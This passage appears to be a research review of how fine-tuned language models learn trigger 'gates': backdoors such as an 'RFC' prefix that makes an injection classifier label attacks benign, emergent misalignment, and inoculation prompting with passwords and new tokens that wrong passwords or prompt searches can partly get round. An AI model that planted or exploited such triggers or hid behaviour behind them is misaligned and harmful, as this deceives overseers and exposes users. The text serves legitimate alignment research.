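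The results are stranger for inoculation prompts, which ask for an unwanted trait during training so that the model shows it less when the prompt is absent. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Afterwards, the model also gave misaligned answers under "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", a prompt that had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. The gate seems to respond to any system prompt, or to sentences that begin "You are a". The prompt's meaning apparently contributes as well, since misaligned answers were especially common under a prompt that encourages political incorrectness and begins "You tell it like it is".

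In a further experiment, the training data combined 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 in which the assistant's answers matched Hitler's biography. Each of the 90 came with an unusual formatting instruction. The inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the trained models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler with the formatting instruction but no system prompt, but they nearly always did with the inoculation prompt. They also did so at substantial rates under "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even under "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

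The gate seems to respond to mentions of unexpected characters, whether the prompt asks for them or forbids them. A gate that represented what the prompt asks for would distinguish these two opposite instructions, which share most of their words and concepts and differ mainly in the word "never". The gate also depends on the formatting instruction, since the models behaved normally without it.

Models trained on identical data did not always learn the same gate. Under "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never called themselves Hitler and others did so 90% of the time, though they differed only in random seed. With another inoculation prompt, about giving the answer of a well-known person from the 20th century, the behaviour returned only under near-copies of that prompt.

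Where the behaviour appears also depends on which model wrote the training answers. In one dataset, the inoculation prompt asked for wrong answers to trivia questions. After GPT-4.1 trained on answers written by another model, a prompt asking for right answers could also trigger misalignment. After it trained on its own answers to the same questions, only the exact inoculation prompt did. Presumably, GPT-4.1 predicts answers in another model's style less accurately, so training on them changes its weights more.

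Developers can create such gates by accident. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched commercial models for ordinary behaviours that appeared in the wrong places. Asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said no and then gave the correct answer as 5+8=13. GPT-5.1 replied with code to a message that repeated the word "if" several times. To find such cases, the researchers described prompts by attributes such as "uses technical vocabulary", wrote new prompts from combinations of attributes, and favoured attributes from the prompts that produced the worst failures. When they reworded each prompt 20 times, the failure rates fell only slightly, so the failures did not depend much on exact wording. In the commercial models, they could not observe which feature of a prompt was responsible. For Tülu 3, whose training data is public, they traced several failures to accidental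 patterns in that data.

### A narrow boundary without negatives

In most of the experiments so far, benign examples helped to mark the boundary. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, left them out. Every training example contained harmful advice, and every request ended with an instruction to answer within start and end tags, which the answer followed. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to the standard questions, without and then with the instruction:

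| Harmful advice in training | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.0 / 22.8 | 0.2 / 13.0 | 1.0 / 12.2 |
| Extreme sports | 2.5 / 25.0 | 1.25 / 8.75 | 2.5 / 26.25 |
| Finance | 16.25 / 40.0 | 13.75 / 21.25 | 6.25 / 32.5 |

Saxena calls this semantic containment. The same medical data without the tags produced misaligned answers to 9.5–23.5% of ordinary questions, so besides adding harm to prompts that contained it, the instruction kept the harm from spreading to other prompts. Adding an equal amount of benign medical data changed little.

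The simple gradient model instead predicts that, without negatives, the behaviour should leak to almost all untriggered chat questions. Suppose each training prompt's activation is the sum of a part common to all chat questions, with length 3, and a perpendicular part for the trigger, with length 1. With no negatives to subtract the common part, the read direction is the sum of both parts. A triggered question then scores 3² + 1² = 10 and an untriggered one scores 3² = 9, so only a threshold between 9 and 10 would separate them. Untriggered negatives with equal and opposite weight would cancel the common part and leave scores of 1 and 0.

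One explanation is that the trigger also changes the answer, which already contains the opening tag by the time the model writes the harmful advice. The gate may respond to that tag instead of the user's instruction, in which case the trigger would account for a larger share of the activation than calculated. Researchers could test this by supplying the opening tag without the instruction, or by giving the instruction and forcing an answer without the tag.

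Saxena's tests of reworded triggers don't show whether the gate responds to the meaning of the instruction or to the tags in the answer. Qwen gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time with the original instruction, 11.2% with a direct paraphrase and 10.0% with a vaguer version. Saxena concludes that the model responds to the instruction's meaning. But all three versions ask for the same tags, so they would work with either kind of gate.

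The same problem affects a second trigger, an instruction for Qwen to start its response with "it looks like a duck". The rate was 17.5% with this phrase, 23.8% with "quacks", 17.5% with "walks" and 15.0% with "it's probably a duck". These rates, like those for sports and finance, are all multiples of 1.25% before rounding, which suggests 80 answers per condition. "Quacks" would then be ahead of the original phrase by five answers. Every version is also an instruction to begin with an odd phrase, so showing that ducks matter would require a comparison with a phrase about something else, such as a trumpet.

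Zhao and colleagues' results with a session-number trigger give some support to the answer-format explanation. The number did not affect how answers began, and misalignment leaked widely to prompts without it. However, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on financial advice, and misalignment also leaked with that combination in Saxena's experiment, so the contrast may be due as much to the financial data as to the trigger. Putting a session number before the medical data would separate the two effects.

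Saxena attributes the leakage in finance to financial concepts overlapping with general knowledge. A simpler explanation may be that the standard set of eight questions includes "How do I make a quick buck?", which a model trained to give risky financial advice is likely to answer with such advice. This question alone could add up to 12.5 percentage points to the untriggered rate, which is most of the leakage in Qwen and could be nearly all of it in the other two models.

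A fixed answer format cannot be the only cause of containment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the "malicious, evil" prompt, which did not dictate a format. They also used no benign examples, yet the misalignment was still weaker without a system prompt. However, unlike an instruction about tags or ducks, the "malicious, evil" prompt describes the bad behaviour.

Alternatively, the threshold may really lie between the two scores. The original model strongly tends to give good answers, and training has to overcome this only on triggered prompts. As it succeeds, the errors shrink and the pushes weaken, so training may end with triggered prompts just above the threshold and the others just below. In that case, longer training should weaken the containment. Saxena did not measure activations and leaves the mechanism open.

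### Boundaries that follow the words of the trigger

Saxena contrasts these results with conventional backdoors, which are supposed to fail when the trigger changes slightly. Tests of altered triggers give a more complicated picture. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B to label prompts as benign or as injections, which are attempts to hijack a model with hidden instructions. The training data contained 546 ordinary examples and up to 50 injections that began "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and had the label "benign". (RFCs are numbered documents that define internet standards.) Lelle then tried 42 prefixes on new injections. The table shows how often the model let them through after training on 50 poisoned examples:

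| Prefix | Injections labelled benign |
|---|---|
| The trained trigger | 100% |
| Other RFCs, with a section number | 96% |
| Other RFCs, without a section number | 90% |
| Other technical standards (ISO, NIST and similar), with a section number | 17% |
| The same standards, without a section number | 18% |
| A section number alone | 5% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% |

The training data fits "RFC" and "citation of a technical standard" equally well, but the model mostly used the narrower condition. The broader one seems to contribute a little, since other standards triggered the behaviour more often than random phrases did. Lelle describes the gate as the literal token "RFC", but it must be slightly more general, because lower-case "rfc" also worked and is usually tokenized differently.

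With more poisoned examples, the behaviour spread further beyond the exact trigger. With 20 examples, the exact trigger produced the behaviour 53% of the time and other RFCs 26%. With 25, the rates were 100% and 92%. The model may rely on many features of the exact string early on, and later mainly on the strongest of them.

Llama 3.2 1B learned a different gate from the same kind of data. It let injections through 90% of the time after any prefix that began with "per", including random phrases, and 5% of the time after other prefixes. Since the trigger was the same, the difference must come from the models or from details of their training. Qwen learned another gate when the trigger was a longer one about an admin override. Injections still got through when the trigger's verb or ending changed, but not when its capital letters did, and no other category of prefix worked.

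Lelle patched activations to locate the backdoor in Qwen. Patching one part of the MLP blocks in the middle and late layers reduced the trigger's success rate from 73% to 3%. This shows which components the behaviour depends on, but not what feature they respond to.

In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to mislabel film reviews and other texts that mention "James Bond". In Llama 3.2 3B, the full name produced the wrong label about 87% of the time, "James" alone about 43% and "Bond" alone about 41%, compared with about 20% for an untrained name. Reversing the order weakened the effect. "Jim Bond" and "James Bind" still worked to some extent, which suggests that the gate is built from the words. We can't rule out that the concept of the spy also contributes, because the tests did not include a phrase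 like "agent 007".

Some backdoored models respond to more than the exact trigger they were trained on. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative trigger words also elicited harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. Khilar considers it plausible that training one trigger makes close variants work too, and therefore calls the word recovered from the weights equivalent to the trigger rather than the trigger itself.

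### What makes a boundary broad or narrow

How much the trigger varies in training probably affects where the behaviour appears. The fish recipes cover more than a thousand dishes with no single word common to all of them, so in the linear account the features for particular words mostly average out while the feature for fish accumulates. When the trigger is a fixed string, the features for its individual words accumulate along with those for its meaning, and one word may dominate, as "RFC" and "per" did. The behaviour then also appears on prompts that share the wording, even if they mean something else. For example, a prompt that forbids unexpected characters can set off a behaviour trained under a prompt that asks for them.

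Sivapiromrat and colleagues ran a similar test, training models on "James Bond" and two other triggers at once. When the other triggers consisted of similar words, such as "Jim Bar" and "John Land", "James" alone set off the behaviour 71% of the time. When they consisted of less similar words, it did so 43% of the time, no more often than in models trained only on "James Bond". Both cases used the same number of triggers, so the similarity of the words must have widened the boundary. The team chose the words by their embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens, but did not identify a gate inside the trained models.

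The choice of negative examples also affects what can act as the gate. In Lelle's data, the ordinary examples belong to the same task and differ mainly in lacking the prefix, so little besides the prefix can act as the gate. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, matched the examples more closely by using the same 500 requests twice, once with a trigger and an answer in a bad character, and once with no trigger and a good answer. The bad character then appeared at close to its original level when the trigger was absent. They also found overlapping representations of character across several kinds of failure, but this evidence is correlational and concerns the payload. In the mixture of insecure code and chat, the two halves differ in topic, format and wording, and all of these can remain part of the gate.

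The choice of tests also affects how broad a boundary looks. Lelle changed the prefix but always kept the classification task, while Dubiński and colleagues moved from recipes to questions about money and boredom. A model's boundary could easily be narrow in one of these directions and broad in the other.

### How far behaviour can identify the gate

Observing where the behaviour appears can rule out some candidate gates. ISO and NIST citations fail to trigger it, which rules out a gate that responds equally to every technical standard, and the maritime answers make a gate for recipes alone unlikely. But these tests can't distinguish between features that are active on the same prompts. The rates also depend on the payload, since a question may activate the gate strongly but leave little room for a harmful answer.

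A behavioural test can also miss a signal that is present but too weak to trigger the behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues applied activation matching to a version of Llama 2 7B that repeats a hateful sentence when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The prompts that stood out most were related phrases, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them triggered the behaviour. In another model, whose trigger was a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method picked out prompts that ask for an archaic character, which did not trigger the behaviour either. Both models process related prompts unusually, even though their behaviour alone suggests that they respond only to exact strings. This is not necessarily because of a weak signal from the gate.

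*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) combines behavioural tests with measurements inside the model. The researchers fine-tuned four models on harmless advice, such as advice to keep or share research data, then tested them on questions where the same advice would be harmful, such as what to do with an app's user data. They deliberately worded the test questions to resemble the training questions. Misaligned answers to the privacy questions rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%, while results on general alignment tests changed little. Rewording the test questions lowered these rates, but they stayed well above the original models' rates even when the new wording left out the 20 most influential words.

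In the original models, the last-token activations of a training question and a test question were almost as similar as those of two training questions. Fine-tuning also moved both sets of activations in similar directions. Adding the average movement of the training questions to the original models' activations on the test questions produced more misaligned answers than adding a random vector. Subtracting the test questions' average activation from the training questions' activations during training reduced misalignment in most settings.

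This is better evidence than any of the purely behavioural studies provide that similarity before fine-tuning helps determine where a behaviour spreads. However, it does not show which feature is the gate, because the average activation of the test questions includes everything they have in common, from the English language to the form of a request for advice. The intervention also made the models learn the training answers less well, with an average loss of 1.32 instead of 0.94, which could account for some of the reduction.

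For the fish model, one could record the activations of individual features in the original Qwen on the marine, cooking and everyday sentences. If ordering the sentences by the activation of a "cooking" feature matched their order by misalignment rate, and ordering them by a "fish" feature did not, one would ablate the "cooking" feature first in the fine-tuned model.

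## Can a designer choose the gate?

A designer might try to choose the gate before training instead of looking for it afterwards. This would be most useful when the training data mixes something good with something harmful. Suppose the nurse's checklists are well organised but contain dangerous medical advice. The designer would want the model to learn the format in general, but to give the dangerous advice only under a condition that never arises in deployment.

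The simplest attempt to choose the gate is inoculation prompting, in which a prompt asks for the unwanted trait during training and is removed at deployment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. Without a system prompt in training, the model learned both habits. When "You always speak in Spanish" came before every training example, the model later answered ordinary questions in English, often still in capitals. When the prompt was about capitals instead, the model learned Spanish and almost never used capitals.

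The linear account of training allows two explanations. If the original model already answers in Spanish when told to, the Spanish words produce small error signals, so training stores little about Spanish in the weights. Training may instead strengthen the trait but store it together with the prompt's features, which are active in every example. The prompt then becomes part of the gate, and the trait is weaker without it. Tan and colleagues emphasise the first explanation, but they think inoculated models may also learn to show the trait only in certain contexts.

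The first explanation is incomplete, because training can make the trait much stronger under the prompt. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on reckless advice about extreme sports, with the prompt "You give dangerous extreme sports advice." Under that prompt, the original model gave misaligned answers to about 5% of general questions. After training, the rate under the prompt and close variants of it was 43.9%. Inoculation prompting had created a gate that anyone could activate by typing ordinary English.

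### Does the prompt have to describe the trait?

Tan and colleagues compared four prompts on insecure code, which normally causes emergent misalignment. "You are a malicious, evil assistant" worked, and so did a description of a model whose code often has subtle errors. A meaningless string did not work, nor did a placebo worded almost the same as that description but with no mention of errors. Prompts that mentioned malice worked better than prompts that mentioned only evil.

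The prompt may also need to describe the condition. In another experiment, the training data contained insecure code after a trigger string and secure code elsewhere. Telling the model to be malicious whenever the user's message contained an unusual token largely disabled the trigger, even without specifying the token. Telling it to be malicious without giving a condition was much less effective.

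These results suggest that the prompt works through associations the model already has. To test this, Tan and colleagues created two associations by training Qwen2.5-7B to answer in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on capitalised Spanish with "You are Bob" before every example. The model learned the capitals but not the Spanish, much as if the prompt had asked for Spanish. The name "Bob" has no natural connection with Spanish, so the effect must have come from the earlier training. But "You are Alice" had a weaker effect and did not fully separate the two behaviours, so an existing association helps but doesn't guarantee a good inoculation prompt.

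### The effect of any fixed prompt

Riché and Warncke raised an objection in a February 2026 blog post, *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*. As Africa and Holmes summarise it, part of the benefit comes from conditioning on any fixed training prompt, whatever its content. The linear account predicts this, because the read direction retains features common to all the training prompts. Removing the prompt should also weaken anything else the model learned from the same examples, including the habits the developer wanted.

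One way to test the objection is to rephrase the prompt from example to example. As with the varied fish recipes, the gate should then depend less on particular words. Africa and Holmes compared fixed and rephrased prompts on the sports data, in which the answers also contained a desired trait, historical background about the sport. The table gives the average danger of the advice, from 0 to 1, under prompts that did not ask for danger, and the percentage of answers with historical background:

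| Model | Danger: no inoculation | Danger: fixed prompt | Danger: rephrased prompts | History: no inoculation | History: fixed prompt | History: rephrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.887 | 0.285 | 0.645 | 89.7 | 19.3 | 71.7 |
| Gemma | 0.769 | 0.194 | 0.220 | 94.5 | 14.3 | 23.2 |
| OLMo | 0.425 | 0.424 | 0.564 | 49.5 | 25.8 | 45.2 |

The Qwen results fit the objection well. Rephrasing removed about 60% of the protection and brought back most of the history. The prompt doesn't mention history, so its instructions can't easily explain why history was lost under the fixed prompt. On Gemma, rephrasing made little difference to either trait. The model may have tied both traits to something the rephrased prompts shared, possibly including their meaning. On OLMo, the fixed prompt gave no protection.

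But conditioning on a fixed prompt can't be the whole explanation, because Tan and colleagues' placebo was as fixed as the prompt that worked. A meaningful prompt probably reduces how much the model has to learn about the trait, while its constant presence makes it part of the gate for everything the model does learn.

### Clean examples under nearby prompts

In plain inoculation prompting, every example comes with the same prompt, so the training data contains no negatives. The gate can then include the prompt's topic, its wording and its form, which may be why even prompts with the opposite meaning can trigger the trait. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, address this with stratified inoculation prompting. They assume that the developer can identify a few clean examples, which show the desired trait without the unwanted one. The remaining examples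 keep the inoculation prompt, while the clean ones appear under four other kinds of prompt:

- neutral prompts, such as "You are a helpful assistant", or no system prompt;
- unrelated statements, such as "Honey can remain edible for very long periods";
- requests for the opposite behaviour, such as "You provide careful, responsible financial guidance";
- an instruction that quotes the inoculation prompt and tells the model not to follow it.

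The last two kinds are near-miss negatives. The quoted prompt is especially close because it contains every word of the inoculation prompt. To separate the two, the gate has to respond to whether the instruction applies.

Clean examples made up 5% of the available data, and the researchers repeated them until they filled 25% of the training positions. They then tested each model under prompts that did not request the unwanted trait, including prompts that negated it, shared a keyword with the inoculation prompt or had a similar form. The table gives the average strength of the trait under these prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column is for models trained on a full-sized set of clean examples:

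| Unwanted trait | Inoculation prompting | Stratified inoculation | Clean examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 50.7 | 25.3 | 21.2 |
| Writing in capitals | 31.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Poetic style | 21.0 | 14.1 | 17.1 |
| Dangerous sports advice | 62.5 | 31.6 | 30.1 |
| Harmful financial advice | 79.1 | 28.6 | 3.9 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 72.9 | 29.7 | 19.7 |

The boundary narrowed in every case. Emergent misalignment also fell, from 28.5% to 12.6% for the financial data and from 29.3% to 10.6% for the medical data. In a control, the researchers kept the same examples and repetitions but put the inoculation prompt before every example. Leakage was higher, so the prompts used for the clean examples matter. Giving the clean examples a single neutral prompt reduced average leakage, and varied prompts reduced it further. The varied prompts included both near-misses and unrelated statements,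 so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the near-misses.

Mistakes in selecting the clean examples do harm mainly in one direction. Leakage rose substantially when examples with the unwanted trait appeared under the other prompts, because they taught the model to show the trait there. Clean examples under the inoculation prompt did little harm. Dymkiewicz and colleagues added them deliberately to weaken the trait under that prompt, and its strength fell roughly in proportion to the share of clean answers, up to the 50% they tested. Adding clean answers weakens the link from the gate to the payload but doesn't make the gate narrower.

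The gates that remained did not exactly match the meaning of the prompts. For all three kinds of harmful advice, leakage was highest under prompts with the same form as the inoculation prompt, such as "You give thorough financial advice". The model trained to write in capitals showed the opposite error. It scored 90.6 under its inoculation prompt but only 14.0 under other requests for capitals, so its gate seems to respond more to the prompt's wording than to the idea of writing in capitals.

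Dymkiewicz and colleagues also added a clause to the inoculation prompt that made it apply only when a password was present, and included clean examples with wrong passwords. With the inoculation prompt and the right password, the three models trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers to 50–77% of general questions. When the password was wrong, altered or missing, the rate was never above 16.4%. The designer had therefore made an arbitrary string an important part of the gate. But misalignment did not strictly require both the inoculation prompt and the password. In the medical model, the password raised misalignment from 12.2% to 25.0% even with the ordinary helpful-assistant prompt. We would expect this from a gate that adds up evidence from the prompt and the password.

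The lock gives a developer some control over who can activate the gate, because the developer can filter the password out of users' messages. It was less secure when Africa and Holmes reproduced it in other models, where altered spellings and some wrong passwords brought back part of the dangerous advice.

### A new token defined by documents

A token that users cannot type would make a better password, but Tan and colleagues' results suggest that a new token would make a poor inoculation prompt, because the model associates nothing with it. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to create the associations during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. They added a quarantine token to Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter base model, and trained the model on about 300 million tokens of synthetic documents. The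 documents describe AI systems that misbehave in a mode named by this token and behave normally outside it.

After teaching the model to chat, they fine-tuned it on risky advice under system prompts that said it was in this mode. Without the token, the model gave risky advice on 21% of new questions of the same kind, and its misalignment rate on broader tests was 17%. A model trained with the same prompts but no documents had rates of 49% and 41%. The documents helped, but ordinary inoculation prompting reduced risky advice further and did about as well on the broader tests.

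The boundary also leaked onto plain English. The researchers told the model that it was in "quarantine", "simulation" or "sandbox" mode, without using the token:

| System prompt | Risky advice (%) | Misalignment on broader tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No mode mentioned | 21 | 17 |
| Sandbox mode | 38 | 27 |
| Simulation mode | 43 | 33 |
| Quarantine mode | 51 | 37 |

Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, all four prompts gave misalignment rates between 0% and 2%, so the words alone do not cause misalignment. The documents explained the token in English, so the token probably came to activate features the model already used for quarantines and controlled tests. Fine-tuning would then link the risky advice to those features, which English words also activate. The shared phrase "in ... mode" could explain part of the effect, and testing an unrelated word in the same sentence would help measure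 how much.

In a second set of experiments, O'Brien and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of training on example answers. English synonyms for the token, and even negated versions of the training prompt, often still elicited misalignment, though its strength varied widely between runs. Some of these models were trained to give risky advice while following formatting rules, and they became more misaligned whenever a question included such rules. The format had become part of the gate, although the designers had intended the token to be the gate.

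Further controls support part of Riché and Warncke's objection. The team wrote documents that associated the token with baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or described a mode that changed nothing. These documents still reduced misalignment by an average of 9 percentage points on risky advice and 13 on the broader tests, compared with 31 and 20 for documents about unsafe behaviour. Some of the benefit therefore comes simply from having a distinct context.

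### A new token trained on the frozen model

Africa and Holmes define their token with examples instead of documents. They add two vectors to the model's vocabulary, one for reading the token and one for writing it. Both start as copies of the vectors for the word "thing". They train only these two vectors, using about 1,000 pairs of answers to the same request, one reckless and one safe. The training questions use the token as the name of whatever distinguishes the reckless answer. For example, the model is asked whether an answer contains it, or which of two answers contains more of it.

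The token alone then serves as the inoculation prompt. Half of the fine-tuning examples contain reckless advice under the token. The other half are 500 clean examples repeated under the same four kinds of prompt as in stratified inoculation. The developer trains a LoRA adapter on this data while keeping the token's vectors fixed, then deletes the vectors before deployment. A user cannot recreate the token by typing, because the model splits all typed text into its original vocabulary.

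On the sports data, the researchers asked general questions under the English request for dangerous advice and four close variants. Qwen gave misaligned answers 32.1% of the time after stratified inoculation with the English prompt, but only 0.1% of the time after inoculation with the token. The rate was also lower with the token than with the English prompt in Gemma (5.6% versus 19.5%) and OLMo (1.0% versus 12.2%). The extra clean examples do not explain the difference, since Qwen still gave misaligned answers 27.9% of the time after English inoculation with the same examples.

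This comparison favours the token, because the English request was never its training label. A control called the copied token skips the first stage and keeps the vectors for "thing". It lowered Qwen's rate to 0.7%, nearly as far as the trained token did. To separate the effects of typeability and training, Africa and Holmes also trained the English label on the answer pairs, using a small adapter. The averages below cover sports and finance in all three models. Leakage is the danger of the advice under prompts that do not ask for danger:

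| Training label | Leakage | Misaligned answers under the English request |
|---|---|---|
| English, untrained | 0.126 | 17.9% |
| English, trained on the pairs | 0.123 | 25.7% |
| New token, untrained (copied) | 0.152 | 2.0% |
| New token, trained on the pairs | 0.129 | 1.8% |

Nearly all of the protection against the English request therefore comes from moving the label out of English. Training the English label only made it a stronger trigger. Training the token reduced leakage somewhat, but it helps most when users type something other than the English request.

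In Qwen, typing "thing" to the copied-token model raised the danger of its sports advice by 0.47 compared with the original model, almost as much as the token did (0.52). This was expected, since the word and the token have the same input vector. A second control used a token with a random vector that matched no word. Compared with the original model, typing the single letter "z" raised the danger by 0.27 in this random-token model and lowered it by 0.24 in the trained-token model. The models with untrained tokens seem to have learned a gate that responds partly to any one-token system prompt. This failure is not universal, since the random token came close to the trained one in Gemma.

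The starting point of training matters too. When Africa and Holmes copied the token's initial vectors from "dangerous" instead of "thing", misalignment under the English request rose to 23% in Gemma. The label probably kept features that the word "dangerous" also activates.

### How far the label is from ordinary text

The trained token might simply be hard to guess, with some English prompt producing nearly the same activations. To check this, Africa and Holmes recorded the models' activations at the end of the prompt, averaged over the middle third of the layers, under the token and under about 1,040 typed system prompts. They defined the isolation of the token as

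I = (distance from the token's activation to the nearest typed prompt's) / (median distance from a typed prompt's activation to its nearest typed neighbour).

A value near 1 means the token is about as close to typed text as typed prompts are to each other. Only 5% of typed prompts scored above about 2 when substituted for the token in the calculation. The trained token scored 7.9 in Qwen, 2.7 in Gemma and 22.4 in OLMo, while the copied token scored 1.3, 0.7 and 0.2.

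Most of this separation came from fine-tuning. In the frozen models, the trained token scored 3.5, 0.8 and 1.3, so in Gemma and OLMo its score started within the range of the typed prompts. The token also had little of the intended meaning. When asked for a synonym of it, OLMo most often answered "entity" or "object", though Qwen sometimes answered "risky" or "careless". In the frozen models, the English request made reckless answers much more likely, while the token had a small effect in Qwen and none in Gemma.

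This seems to conflict with Tan and colleagues' finding that an inoculation prompt has to describe the trait, but the clean examples may explain the difference. Their inoculated data had no such examples in most experiments, so the result depended heavily on what the prompt already elicited. When half of the examples show the model behaving well without the token, training can turn the token into a gate even if it initially means little to the model. The designer then chooses the gate by creating a distinctive input and supplying contrasting examples, without relying on a suitable pretrained feature.

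The lack of such contrasts may also help explain why the quarantine token leaked. O'Brien and colleagues placed it inside English sentences, and their fine-tuning on risky advice included no clean examples with similar prompts. Africa and Holmes found that adding English words around their own token tied part of the learned behaviour to those words.

In Qwen and OLMo, their gate had apparently also absorbed part of the desired trait. The token made the models more likely to produce words such as "modern" and "originated", which often begin a historical account. The loss of that trait was worst in OLMo's medical advice, where only 14.8% of answers included historical background, compared with 54.7% after stratified inoculation.

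### Access to the behaviour

Deleting the token leaves the behaviour in the model. When Africa and Holmes put the vectors back, the reckless advice returned, with danger more than 0.5 above the original model's. This is evidence about the gate, because the same fine-tuned weights behave differently depending on whether the token can enter the model. The protection therefore depends on controlling both the vectors and the weights.

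Other inputs can trigger the same behaviour without resembling the token. On sports and finance, none of 21 ordinary typed prompts raised the danger more than 0.02 above the original model's level. This excludes role-play prompts, which raised it in some models with or without inoculation. On medical advice, one prompt raised it by 0.27 in Gemma. An automated search with access to the weights found prompts that restored much of the dangerous advice in Gemma and about half as much in OLMo as after English inoculation, but not in Qwen. These prompts asked for bad advice outright, and their activations stayed far from the token's. They probably worked through the models' general ability to follow instructions, a gate that existed before fine-tuning and that deleting a token does not remove.

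The harassment experiment shows the same limitation more clearly. The training data consisted of abusive replies to online posts, and the English label was an instruction to write a mean reply. The original Qwen already followed that instruction, with an average harassment score of 0.59. Inoculation with the token left the score at 0.50, while stratified inoculation in English reduced it to 0.25. In Qwen and Gemma, the token's activations were also no more isolated than those of typed prompts. The token may have been a poor label for abuse because the abusive replies and their polite rewrites also differed in general style.

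### Leakage that no label controls

The token failed to contain sycophancy for a different reason. Africa and Holmes fine-tuned models on conversations in which the assistant confirmed the user's answer to a maths problem. The token's activations were well separated from typed text in both models tested, but this did not help in Qwen because the trait appeared without the token. Under prompts that did not ask for agreement, Qwen trained with the token confirmed wrong answers 27.4% of the time, compared with 17.7% after stratified inoculation and 29.8% with no inoculation.

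Tan and colleagues' explanation may apply here. The English instruction to treat the user's answer as correct already made the original Qwen confirm wrong answers about half the time, so the model had less sycophancy left to learn when trained under that instruction. If the token elicited less agreement at first, training would have had larger errors to correct, and some of the resulting changes may have affected the model on every prompt.

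Africa and Holmes found signs of such a general shift on the sports and finance data. With no system prompt, they measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activation at the start of an answer along the original model's direction for recklessness. Across six differently trained versions of each model, a larger shift tended to go with more leakage. The Spearman rank correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.94 over the six combinations of model and topic. With only six versions in each comparison, the lower correlations are weak evidence. The shift may also reflect the answer the model is about to give rather than what causes that answer.

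If the shift does cause the leakage, part of the trained behaviour has no gate, because fine-tuning has shifted the model towards recklessness even when the label is absent. Neither a better label nor stricter control over who can use it would remove that shift. Persona-preserving regularisation targets it more directly by penalising changes in the model's answers when there is no system prompt. One could test whether the shift is ungated by measuring it on many unrelated prompts. An ungated shift should be about the same size on all of them, and variation with topic or wording would suggest a gate that the designer had not chosen.
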